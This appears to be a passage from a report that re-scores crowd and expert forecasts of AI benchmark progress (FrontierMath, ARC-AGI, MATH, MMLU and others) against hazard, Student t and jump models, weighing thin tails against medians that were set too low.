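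Traders' arguments about FrontierMath show how a score can mislead as well as inform. One trader bet on no because Epoch AI had supposedly found that current architectures could not get past about 70%. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimated a limit only for models that existed in October 2025. The best single run had solved 29% of the problems, and all the runs of all the models together had solved 57%. Epoch AI guessed that repeating those same runs indefinitely would stop short of 70%. The same article reported a trend projection in which new models would reach 70% in the first half of 2026.

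That projection was more useful than any of the hazard models. If the score reached 70% only at the end of June 2026 and kept rising at the same pace in logits, it would pass 85% in early November, before the deadline. A cruder line, drawn from 2% at the benchmark's release through the 40% that another trader reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking, reaches 85% in February 2027. The new-method hazard gave only a 9% chance for 2026 because it took no account of the twentyfold rise in the benchmark's record score.

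FrontierMath also counts against the sign of vulnerability used to set v. The mathematics tests got a low v because people find them hard, yet both reached their thresholds. Giving all nine questions a v of 0.3 would have produced an average log score of −1.63, almost the same as the −1.60 with separate values, because the separate values improved the scores on the ARC tests but worsened them on the mathematics tests by about as much.

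### Young benchmarks

The single-benchmark rule came closest to the crowd overall, but only because it is far too aggressive for young benchmarks, as explained earlier, and in 2026 this happened to move its forecasts closer to the crowd's. It gave ARC-AGI-3 an 82% chance of reaching a score of 50% by the end of the year because the test was only seven weeks old. Nothing about the test justified such a high number, since the best AI score at release was 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026).

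The rule's forecast also depends heavily on the date. The traders' price comes from some time between mid-April and mid-June, and the rule gives 93% at the start of that period and 71% at the end. The rule also gave a 48% chance that a model would reach 50% before July, and none did. The traders' 15% was a much better forecast for that deadline.

The rule also did badly in two other cases. In July 2025, it gave a 60% chance that a contest entry would reach 50% on ARC-AGI-2, but the winner scored below 25%. The clearest control case is Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which had 293 forecasters and resolved no. On 1 January 2025, when FrontierMath was less than two months old, the rule would have given an 87% chance of a yes, compared with 26% from the base rate and 12% from the new-method hazard. Metaculus shows no crowd probability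 for the resolved question, so it can't be included in the comparison with forecasters.

Replacing the assumed first-year chance, as Davidson recommends, should correct this. With a first-year chance of 1 in 5, the rule would have given 19% on that FrontierMath question and 10% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest. But its average log score across the nine questions would have been −1.82, worse than the uncorrected rule's −1.29, because several young benchmarks fell almost as fast as the uncorrected rule implied. The correction is still sensible, since 87% for FrontierMath in 2025 is hard to defend.

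When a benchmark is young, the crowd can look worse than the rule on one date and better on another. For the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize, the rule gave 51% in February 2026, slightly more than the traders' 46%. By mid-June the rule had fallen to 31%, because another four months had passed without a win, while the Manifold price was still 45%. The table uses the February figures, which favour the rule.

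### Questions that can't be scored fairly

Several forecasts could not be included in the comparison. Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* stood at 16% with 75 traders in late spring, but its outcome depends on which harness counts. According to Faisal, the best score by early December was 100% with an adapter made for one company's models and 81.2% on the standard harness. If the adapter counts, the question resolves yes, and the single-benchmark rule's forecast of 78% was much more accurate than the traders'. If only the standard harness counts, no model has reached the human baseline so far, which makes the traders' forecast much the better of the two to date.

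Traders had been arguing about the human baseline since the market opened. ARC Prize at first compared each AI run with the second-best human player on each level and capped a level's score at 100%. In April, it switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. The change added only about half a percentage point to scores, but at least one trader sold a position because of it. By September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

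In 2022, the user qumeric opened a Metaculus question about a programming contest, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics*. The 41 forecasters predicted 28 November 2025, but the question resolved almost ten months earlier, on 3 February 2025. The surprise was in the same direction as for ARC-AGI-1, but Metaculus doesn't show when the forecast was made or its spread, so we can't tell how unlikely the forecasters thought an early result was.

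Two control cases have the opposite problem of being too easy. Good Judgment Open asked about the winning score in the 2024 and 2025 ARC contests, and both crowds' final forecasts gave a 1% probability to a score of 85% or more. They made these forecasts as the contests closed, when a hazard model also gives practically zero because no time is left. The 17 forecasters in *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) put 54% on the correct band of 20% to 30%, compared with the 2% that the 2024 crowd put on the correct answer.

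Even a crowd's price only approximates its opinion. In Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, the probabilities of the bands for scores of 50% and above added up to about 25%, while a separate yes/no market on the same event stood at 16% at the same moment. Each market had fewer than a hundred traders, and someone could have profited by betting against the difference. That nine-point gap is larger than some of the gaps between the crowds and the models.

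### Adding a hazard to the crowd's forecast

Replacing a crowd's forecast with a hazard model is a harsh test, because the models ignore so much. A forecaster would more naturally keep the original estimate and add some chance of a new method. If the original probability is p, an extra hazard of 0.15 a year for t years turns it into

1 − (1 − p)·e^(−0.15t).

The 0.15 is the value of νv from the earlier example, applied to every question. It raises the traders' 35% for FrontierMath to 42% and the 45% for the IMO to 49%.

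This adjustment improved the log score by an average of 0.06 per question. It raised the score on all six questions that ended in a yes, by 0.87 in total, and lowered it by 0.34 in total on the three that ended in a no. The score fell most, by 0.16, on the private-set question on ARC-AGI-1, because its deadline was more than a year away.

But nearly three quarters of the net gain came from one question, the one with four forecasters on Metaculus. Without it, the average gain drops from 0.06 to 0.02. The crowd's 12% on that question is interpolated between the day the question opened and a quartile eleven months later, so a slightly different shape for the forecast would change the result for the whole set.

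The traders had presumably also allowed for new methods already, so the extra hazard counts that possibility twice. It improved the score because the crowds had underestimated how fast these tests would fall. Raising all nine probabilities for any other reason would have helped about as much, so the gain is weak evidence for the method-based explanation.

### What nine questions can carry

The forecasters' lead over the single-benchmark rule is 0.53 per question, with a standard error of 0.42 if the questions were independent. Most of that lead comes from the question on the cost-limited version of ARC-AGI-1, where the score was already at 83%. Without that question, the lead shrinks to 0.17. The lead over the base rate is more robust, at 0.72 with a standard error of 0.35, and falls to 0.44 without the same question. The lead over the new-method hazard falls from 0.84 to 0.58.

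These standard errors are too small because the questions overlap. Three concern ARC-AGI-1 and two concern the same IMO. The evidence for the falls of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 comes from one model announced on one day. All nine forecasts were made between July 2024 and May 2026, when reasoning models were improving quickly. If progress had been slower, most of the answers could have been no, and the two cautious models would have looked good.

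People also choose which questions to ask, and a market on a test that nobody expects to move attracts few traders, so the tests with markets tend to be those where scores are already moving. This may be why the hazard that best fits these nine questions is so much higher than the 0.35 falls a year counted across eight benchmarks. Part of the difference also comes from the thresholds, since two of the nine were only 50%. Accelerating progress would produce the same pattern, and nine questions are too few to distinguish it from selection.

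Showing whether the extra hazard helps would take many more questions. If its true gain is 0.06 per question, with the same variation as here, the average gain would be two standard errors above zero after about 33 independent questions. If the true gain is 0.02, the average when the four-person forecast is left out, it would take about 200.

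## Re-scoring forecasts of the score on a set date

A forecast of a score holds more information than a yes-or-no forecast about a threshold, because it shows how far off the forecaster was and in which direction. A contest from 2021, a survey about 2025 and an expert panel that began in 2025 supply ten such forecasts with a published median and a result. (The logits, model scores and interpolations below are this report's own calculations.)

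### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021, the Berkeley machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters had to predict the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had created, consists of competition problems with free-form answers. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a model can recognise images altered to fool it, and Something Something v2 tests whether it can recognise actions in videos.

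| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss in points | Miss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far into the upper tail of the crowd's distribution. The other two were off-centre, but in a range that forecasters had given reasonable probability.

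On some questions, Hypermind's interface capped the spread that a forecaster could enter, which may explain some of the miss on MMLU but very little of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result fell outside his 90% interval because of the cap. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the cap. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast made with a tool that had no cap. That forecast was for MATH in 2026, and the 50.3% reached in 2022 was already at about its 75th percentile.

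Experts appear to have done no better than the forecasters. In 2021, Steinhardt wrote that he was surprised the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Until then the record had stayed at about 7%, so if the contest had closed one day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic.

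### MATH under three models

In logits, MATH started at −2.60 (6.9%). The forecasters expected a rise of 0.7, and the actual rise was 2.6.

To see how forecasts with different tails would have scored, we can keep the forecasters' median as the centre and change only the shape of the distribution around it. The first model is normal with a standard deviation of 0.45 logits, the one-year value from the earlier random-walk example. The second is a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same scale. The third adds upward jumps to the normal model, arriving at a rate of 0.15 a year and averaging 1.5 logits.

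| Model | Chance of at least 50.3% | Log score on 30 June | Log score if the contest had closed on 29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 120,000 | −9.4 | −1.2 |
| Student t | 1.2% | −4.1 | −1.3 |
| Normal with jumps | 4.4% | −3.6 | −1.4 |

The adjustments gain more than 5 points on the real deadline and lose about 0.1 on the earlier one.

The jump model has an unfair advantage here, since its average jump comes from o3's results in December 2024. But a forecaster in 2021 could have found a precedent in LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to guess the last word of a passage. Within a year of the test's publication, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49%, a rise of 2.5 logits from almost the same starting point. People had also tried very few models on MATH by mid-2021, another reason for a wide forecast, whatever its median.

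### Forecasts made after the jump

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had warned that their MMLU median of 72.5% was too low, because combining two published techniques should already have given about 74%.

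Two results can't establish that Steinhardt was well calibrated, but his method is instructive. He listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and more mathematical training data, and estimated the gain from each. Most of these improvements happened, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more general data. The outcome also depended on the contest's rules, because the paper that set the record included a method that added about 10 points but didn't count, since it used excluded training data.

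Forecasts with a longer horizon did worse. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people, some of them subject experts and some superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests), answered questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave these probabilities to what then happened in AI:

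| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The average log score is −1.55 for the experts and −2.60 for the superforecasters. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above the score of Minerva, a model released as the tournament was getting under way. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. A similar Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The experts' median was only 15 points too low, but that close to the ceiling 15 points are 1.5 logits.

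The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. On a logarithmic scale, even the smaller of these errors is larger than the one on MATH. Across all 38 questions with an outcome, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to slow-moving quantities and to unlikely events that didn't happen. Adding upward jumps to every forecast in that tournament would have improved the ones on AI but worsened many of the others.

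### The AI Digest survey for 2025

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in an AI career. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe the questions in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, and Epoch AI compared the answers with the results. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. Fewer than half of the respondents gave an interval.

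| Benchmark | Record before o3 | Median forecast | Result | Intervals with the result inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The medians were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and the intervals were about the right width. On average, 81% of them contained the result, compared with only 58% of the intervals for AI companies' revenue. The OSWorld figure probably refers to the 66.3% that Epoch AI first reported.

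The FrontierMath median of 40% was accurate only because it pooled two groups of forecasts whose separate medians were not. OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of the survey. According to Epoch AI, the median before the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high. Binksmith and colleagues add that o3 had passed the earlier median by the end of 2024, a year before the date in the question.

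Allowing for a jump raised the score by about 4 points for somebody answering in early December, before o3, and lowered it by 0.1 for somebody answering in January, after o3. With the earlier group's median of about 11%, the normal model scores −7.7 and the jump model −3.5. With the later group's median of about 51%, they score −0.5 and −0.6 respectively.

The Cybench forecasts were too low partly because respondents started from an outdated record. The organisers told them it was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with o1. Adding the rise that respondents expected (1.1 logits) to 45% gives a forecast of 71% instead of 62%, which removes about 0.4 of the 1.0-logit miss. Respondents also believed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores, which may explain some of the rest.

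SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark where respondents' forecasts were too high, with the score ending 7 points below the median forecast. Some respondents had reasonably argued that scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-curve and that companies were working hard on this test. Some may also have started from too high a number, o3's 71.7%, which the organisers did not count because they understood it to be the best of five attempts.

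### The LEAP panel and FrontierMath

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of 339 experts, LEAP, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's forecasts for FrontierMath from the summer of 2025. The panelists knew the best score so far was 19%.

| Date | Median expert | Median 25th and 75th percentiles | Median member of the public |
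|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 31% | 23% and 41% | 27% |
| 1 January 2028 | 55% | 38% and 70% | 38% |
| 1 January 2031 | 75% | 52% and 93% | 50% |

At the end of 2025 the record was 40.7%, just inside the experts' upper quartile. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reported 50%, and Todd (2026) put the record at 94% by September 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That is above the experts' upper quartile for 2031. The official figure may differ somewhat, because the panel's question is about the original problems and Epoch AI has since updated the problem set.

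The panel was not asked about the end of 2026. The midpoint between the first two medians, measured in logits, is 43%, so the experts were at least 3.05 logits too low for that date. Todd, who was a panelist, recalls forecasting 32% for the end of 2026. Given the panel's dates, that forecast may well have been for 1 January 2026, in which case he missed by about 9 points rather than 62.

### Ten forecasts re-scored

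The next table shows the results of applying the three models to every question with a percentage score. RE-Bench is missing because its scores can exceed 1. The eight questions from Hypermind and AI Digest count as one-year forecasts. The two LEAP questions have horizons of about 5 and 17 months, for which the random-walk formula gives standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.56 logits. The expected number of jumps is proportional to the horizon.

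| Question | Miss in logits | Log score, normal | Change with Student t | Change with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | +1.94 | −9.41 | +5.26 | +5.80 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | +0.44 | −0.61 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | +0.12 | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | −0.55 | −0.86 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
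| Cybench, end of 2025 | +1.03 | −2.72 | +0.51 | +0.45 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | +0.57 | −0.92 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | +0.03 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (LEAP) | +0.42 | −0.78 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (LEAP, interpolated) | +3.05 | −15.08 | +9.89 | +11.17 |
| Average | +0.69 | −3.09 | +1.49 | +1.69 |

Both adjustments help a great deal on average, but nearly all of the improvement comes from MATH and the last FrontierMath question. Without those two, the average change is −0.04 for the Student t model and −0.01 for the jump model. Like insurance, the adjustments should usually lose a little and occasionally gain a lot. The jump model loses about 0.07 on each of the seven questions where it doesn't help, so it would break even with one case like MATH for about every 80 such losses.

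The models differ much less in CRPS, which averages 0.68 logits for the normal model, 0.66 for the Student t model and 0.60 for the jump model.

The comparison depends partly on the normal model's standard deviation of 0.45, which was a guess. A wider one would have scored better. The best single value in hindsight is 1.2 logits, which gives an average log score of −1.63, close to the Student t model's −1.60 but worse than the jump model's −1.39. The wide normal model also loses 0.42 on each of the eight ordinary questions, much more than either adjustment does. Real forecasters' spreads were also wider than 0.45. If the LEAP experts' own quartiles set the spread, the normal model's score on the last question improves from −15.1 to −7.9, and the gain from adding jumps shrinks from 11 points to 4.

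The average gain from jumps is only 1.4 standard errors above zero, even when the ten questions are treated as independent. But some are related, such as the three about FrontierMath. The result for the end of 2026 is also provisional, although the record can only rise, and a higher record would make every score in that row worse.

### Were the tails too thin?

Forecasts can miss for several reasons, and widening the tails fixes only one of them. If the tails are too thin, the median is about right on average, but results fall outside the stated range too often and on both sides. If the median is too low because progress has sped up, most results land above the forecast, and the misses grow with the horizon. Forecasters may also think of percentages as linear. Todd says he made errors partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from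 10% to 20%. These misses should be worst when scores are near zero.

MATH is the best case for thin tails. The record did nothing for ten months and then rose by 2.6 logits in a day, which no reasonable median would have matched. But the median was slow as well. The forecasters' numbers for 2022 and 2025 imply about 0.7 logits a year, and the actual pace from August 2021 to the start of 2025 was 1.6. At that pace, the forecast for June 2022 would have been about 24%. So of the miss of 1.94 logits, roughly 0.75 came from the slow median and 1.2 from the jump. (A forecaster could not have known the 1.6 in 2021, and it includes the jump itself, so this split is generous to the slow-median explanation.)

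In the AI Digest survey, the respondents' intervals for benchmarks contained the result as often as they should have, so thin tails were not the problem there. The exception was FrontierMath, where the score jumped with o3 within three weeks of the survey's start.

Wider tails would have been a poor fix for the LEAP forecast. Suppose an expert wanted to keep the median of 43% for the end of 2026 and still give a 5% chance to a score of 94% or more. A normal distribution would need a standard deviation of 1.9 logits, and its 90% interval would run from 3% to 94%. The record already stood at 19% and couldn't fall, so the scores below that were impossible. Adding jumps avoids these impossible scores but also leaves the median almost unchanged.

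### Was the median too low?

Eight of the ten misses in the table are upward, which thin tails alone would not produce. The LEAP misses also grew with the horizon, from 0.4 logits after five months to 3.05 after seventeen. The experts' medians imply a rise of 0.5 logits a year from the end of 2025. FrontierMath scores rose by 1.5 logits a year between April and December 2025, and by more than 4 a year from then until September 2026.

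Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or revert, and that he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. That was defensible, but it led him to predict slower progress than occurred. Even somebody who had fully accepted the 2025 pace would have expected only about 65% by September 2026, so the faster trend explains only part of the miss. A further acceleration or a jump must explain the rest, but two dates and two scores aren't enough to tell which.

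The median can be corrected using only earlier data. The median miss in the Hypermind contest was +0.28 logits, and adding 0.28 to every later forecast improves the normal model's total score on the five questions about 2025 by 1.7. Student t tails improve it by 0.07 and jumps by 0.21. On the question for the end of 2026, the shift gains 2.6, far less than the 11 from jumps. Raising the median therefore helps more than adding jumps when misses are ordinary, but less when they are extraordinary.

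The shift worsens the forecast's score by 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified, where people had already expected too much, and it would also have worsened a forecast that isn't in the table. In early 2025, after o3, 15 people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Their median was 65.7% and their lower quartile 52%, but the result was 40.7%. The median was therefore 1.03 logits too high, while the Cybench forecast was too low by exactly the same amount. In Epoch AI's analysis, the writer admits that he too had expected the score to clearly exceed 50%, and thinks he read too much into o3's result.

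The panel's later forecasts also look too low. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. On a logarithmic scale, nearly nine tenths of the expected rise had happened within 18 days. A misunderstanding of percentages can't explain the low forecast, because it was made in hours, which have no ceiling at 100%.

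### Did people think in straight lines?

The forecasts support this explanation less than Todd's account suggests. On MATH, the Hypermind forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022 and a little over 50% in 2025. A straight line from 6.9% to 50% passes through 17% in June 2022 if drawn in percentages and 12% if drawn in logits. The forecast of 12.7% was much closer to the second, so the forecasters had the shape of the curve right but expected slower progress than occurred.

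The AI Digest respondents don't seem to have extrapolated linearly either. Before o3, they expected FrontierMath scores to rise by about 9 points in a year, and afterwards by about 27. In logits, the expected rise went from 1.8 to 1.2. People who thought in points probably wouldn't have tripled their expected gain, although o3 may have made them more optimistic.

The evidence from LEAP is mixed. One panelist wrote that accuracy had gone from zero to 19% in just under a year. Extending that at 19 points a year gives 32% at the end of 2025, close to the experts' median of 31%. But the same line reaches 51% at the end of 2026 and 70% a year later, well above the 43% and 55% that the experts' medians imply. Some panelists expected slower progress because they believed that the fastest part of the S-curve was over, that good mathematical data were scarce, or that companies would lose interest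 in the test.

Switching to logits would not have been a safe fix. Murphy and colleagues put the best score for June 2024 at about 1%. A straight line in logits from there through 19% in April 2025 reaches 77% by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 40.7%, and 99% by the end of 2026. Had the LEAP experts used this line, their forecast for the end of 2025 would have been 1.6 logits too high instead of 0.4 too low, but their forecast for the end of 2026 would have been much closer. The slope depends on the 1% score, so the earlier problem with scores near zero returns.

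In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market on the hardest FrontierMath problems, had a median forecast of about 68% for the end of the year and gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. A normal distribution in logits with the same quartiles would have given that band about 1%, so the traders had already allowed for a fatter upper tail. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 98%. The traders' log score for the correct band was −3.2, compared with −4.6 for the normal distribution. The fatter tail improved the log score by 1.4 points, but a median closer to the result would have improved it more.
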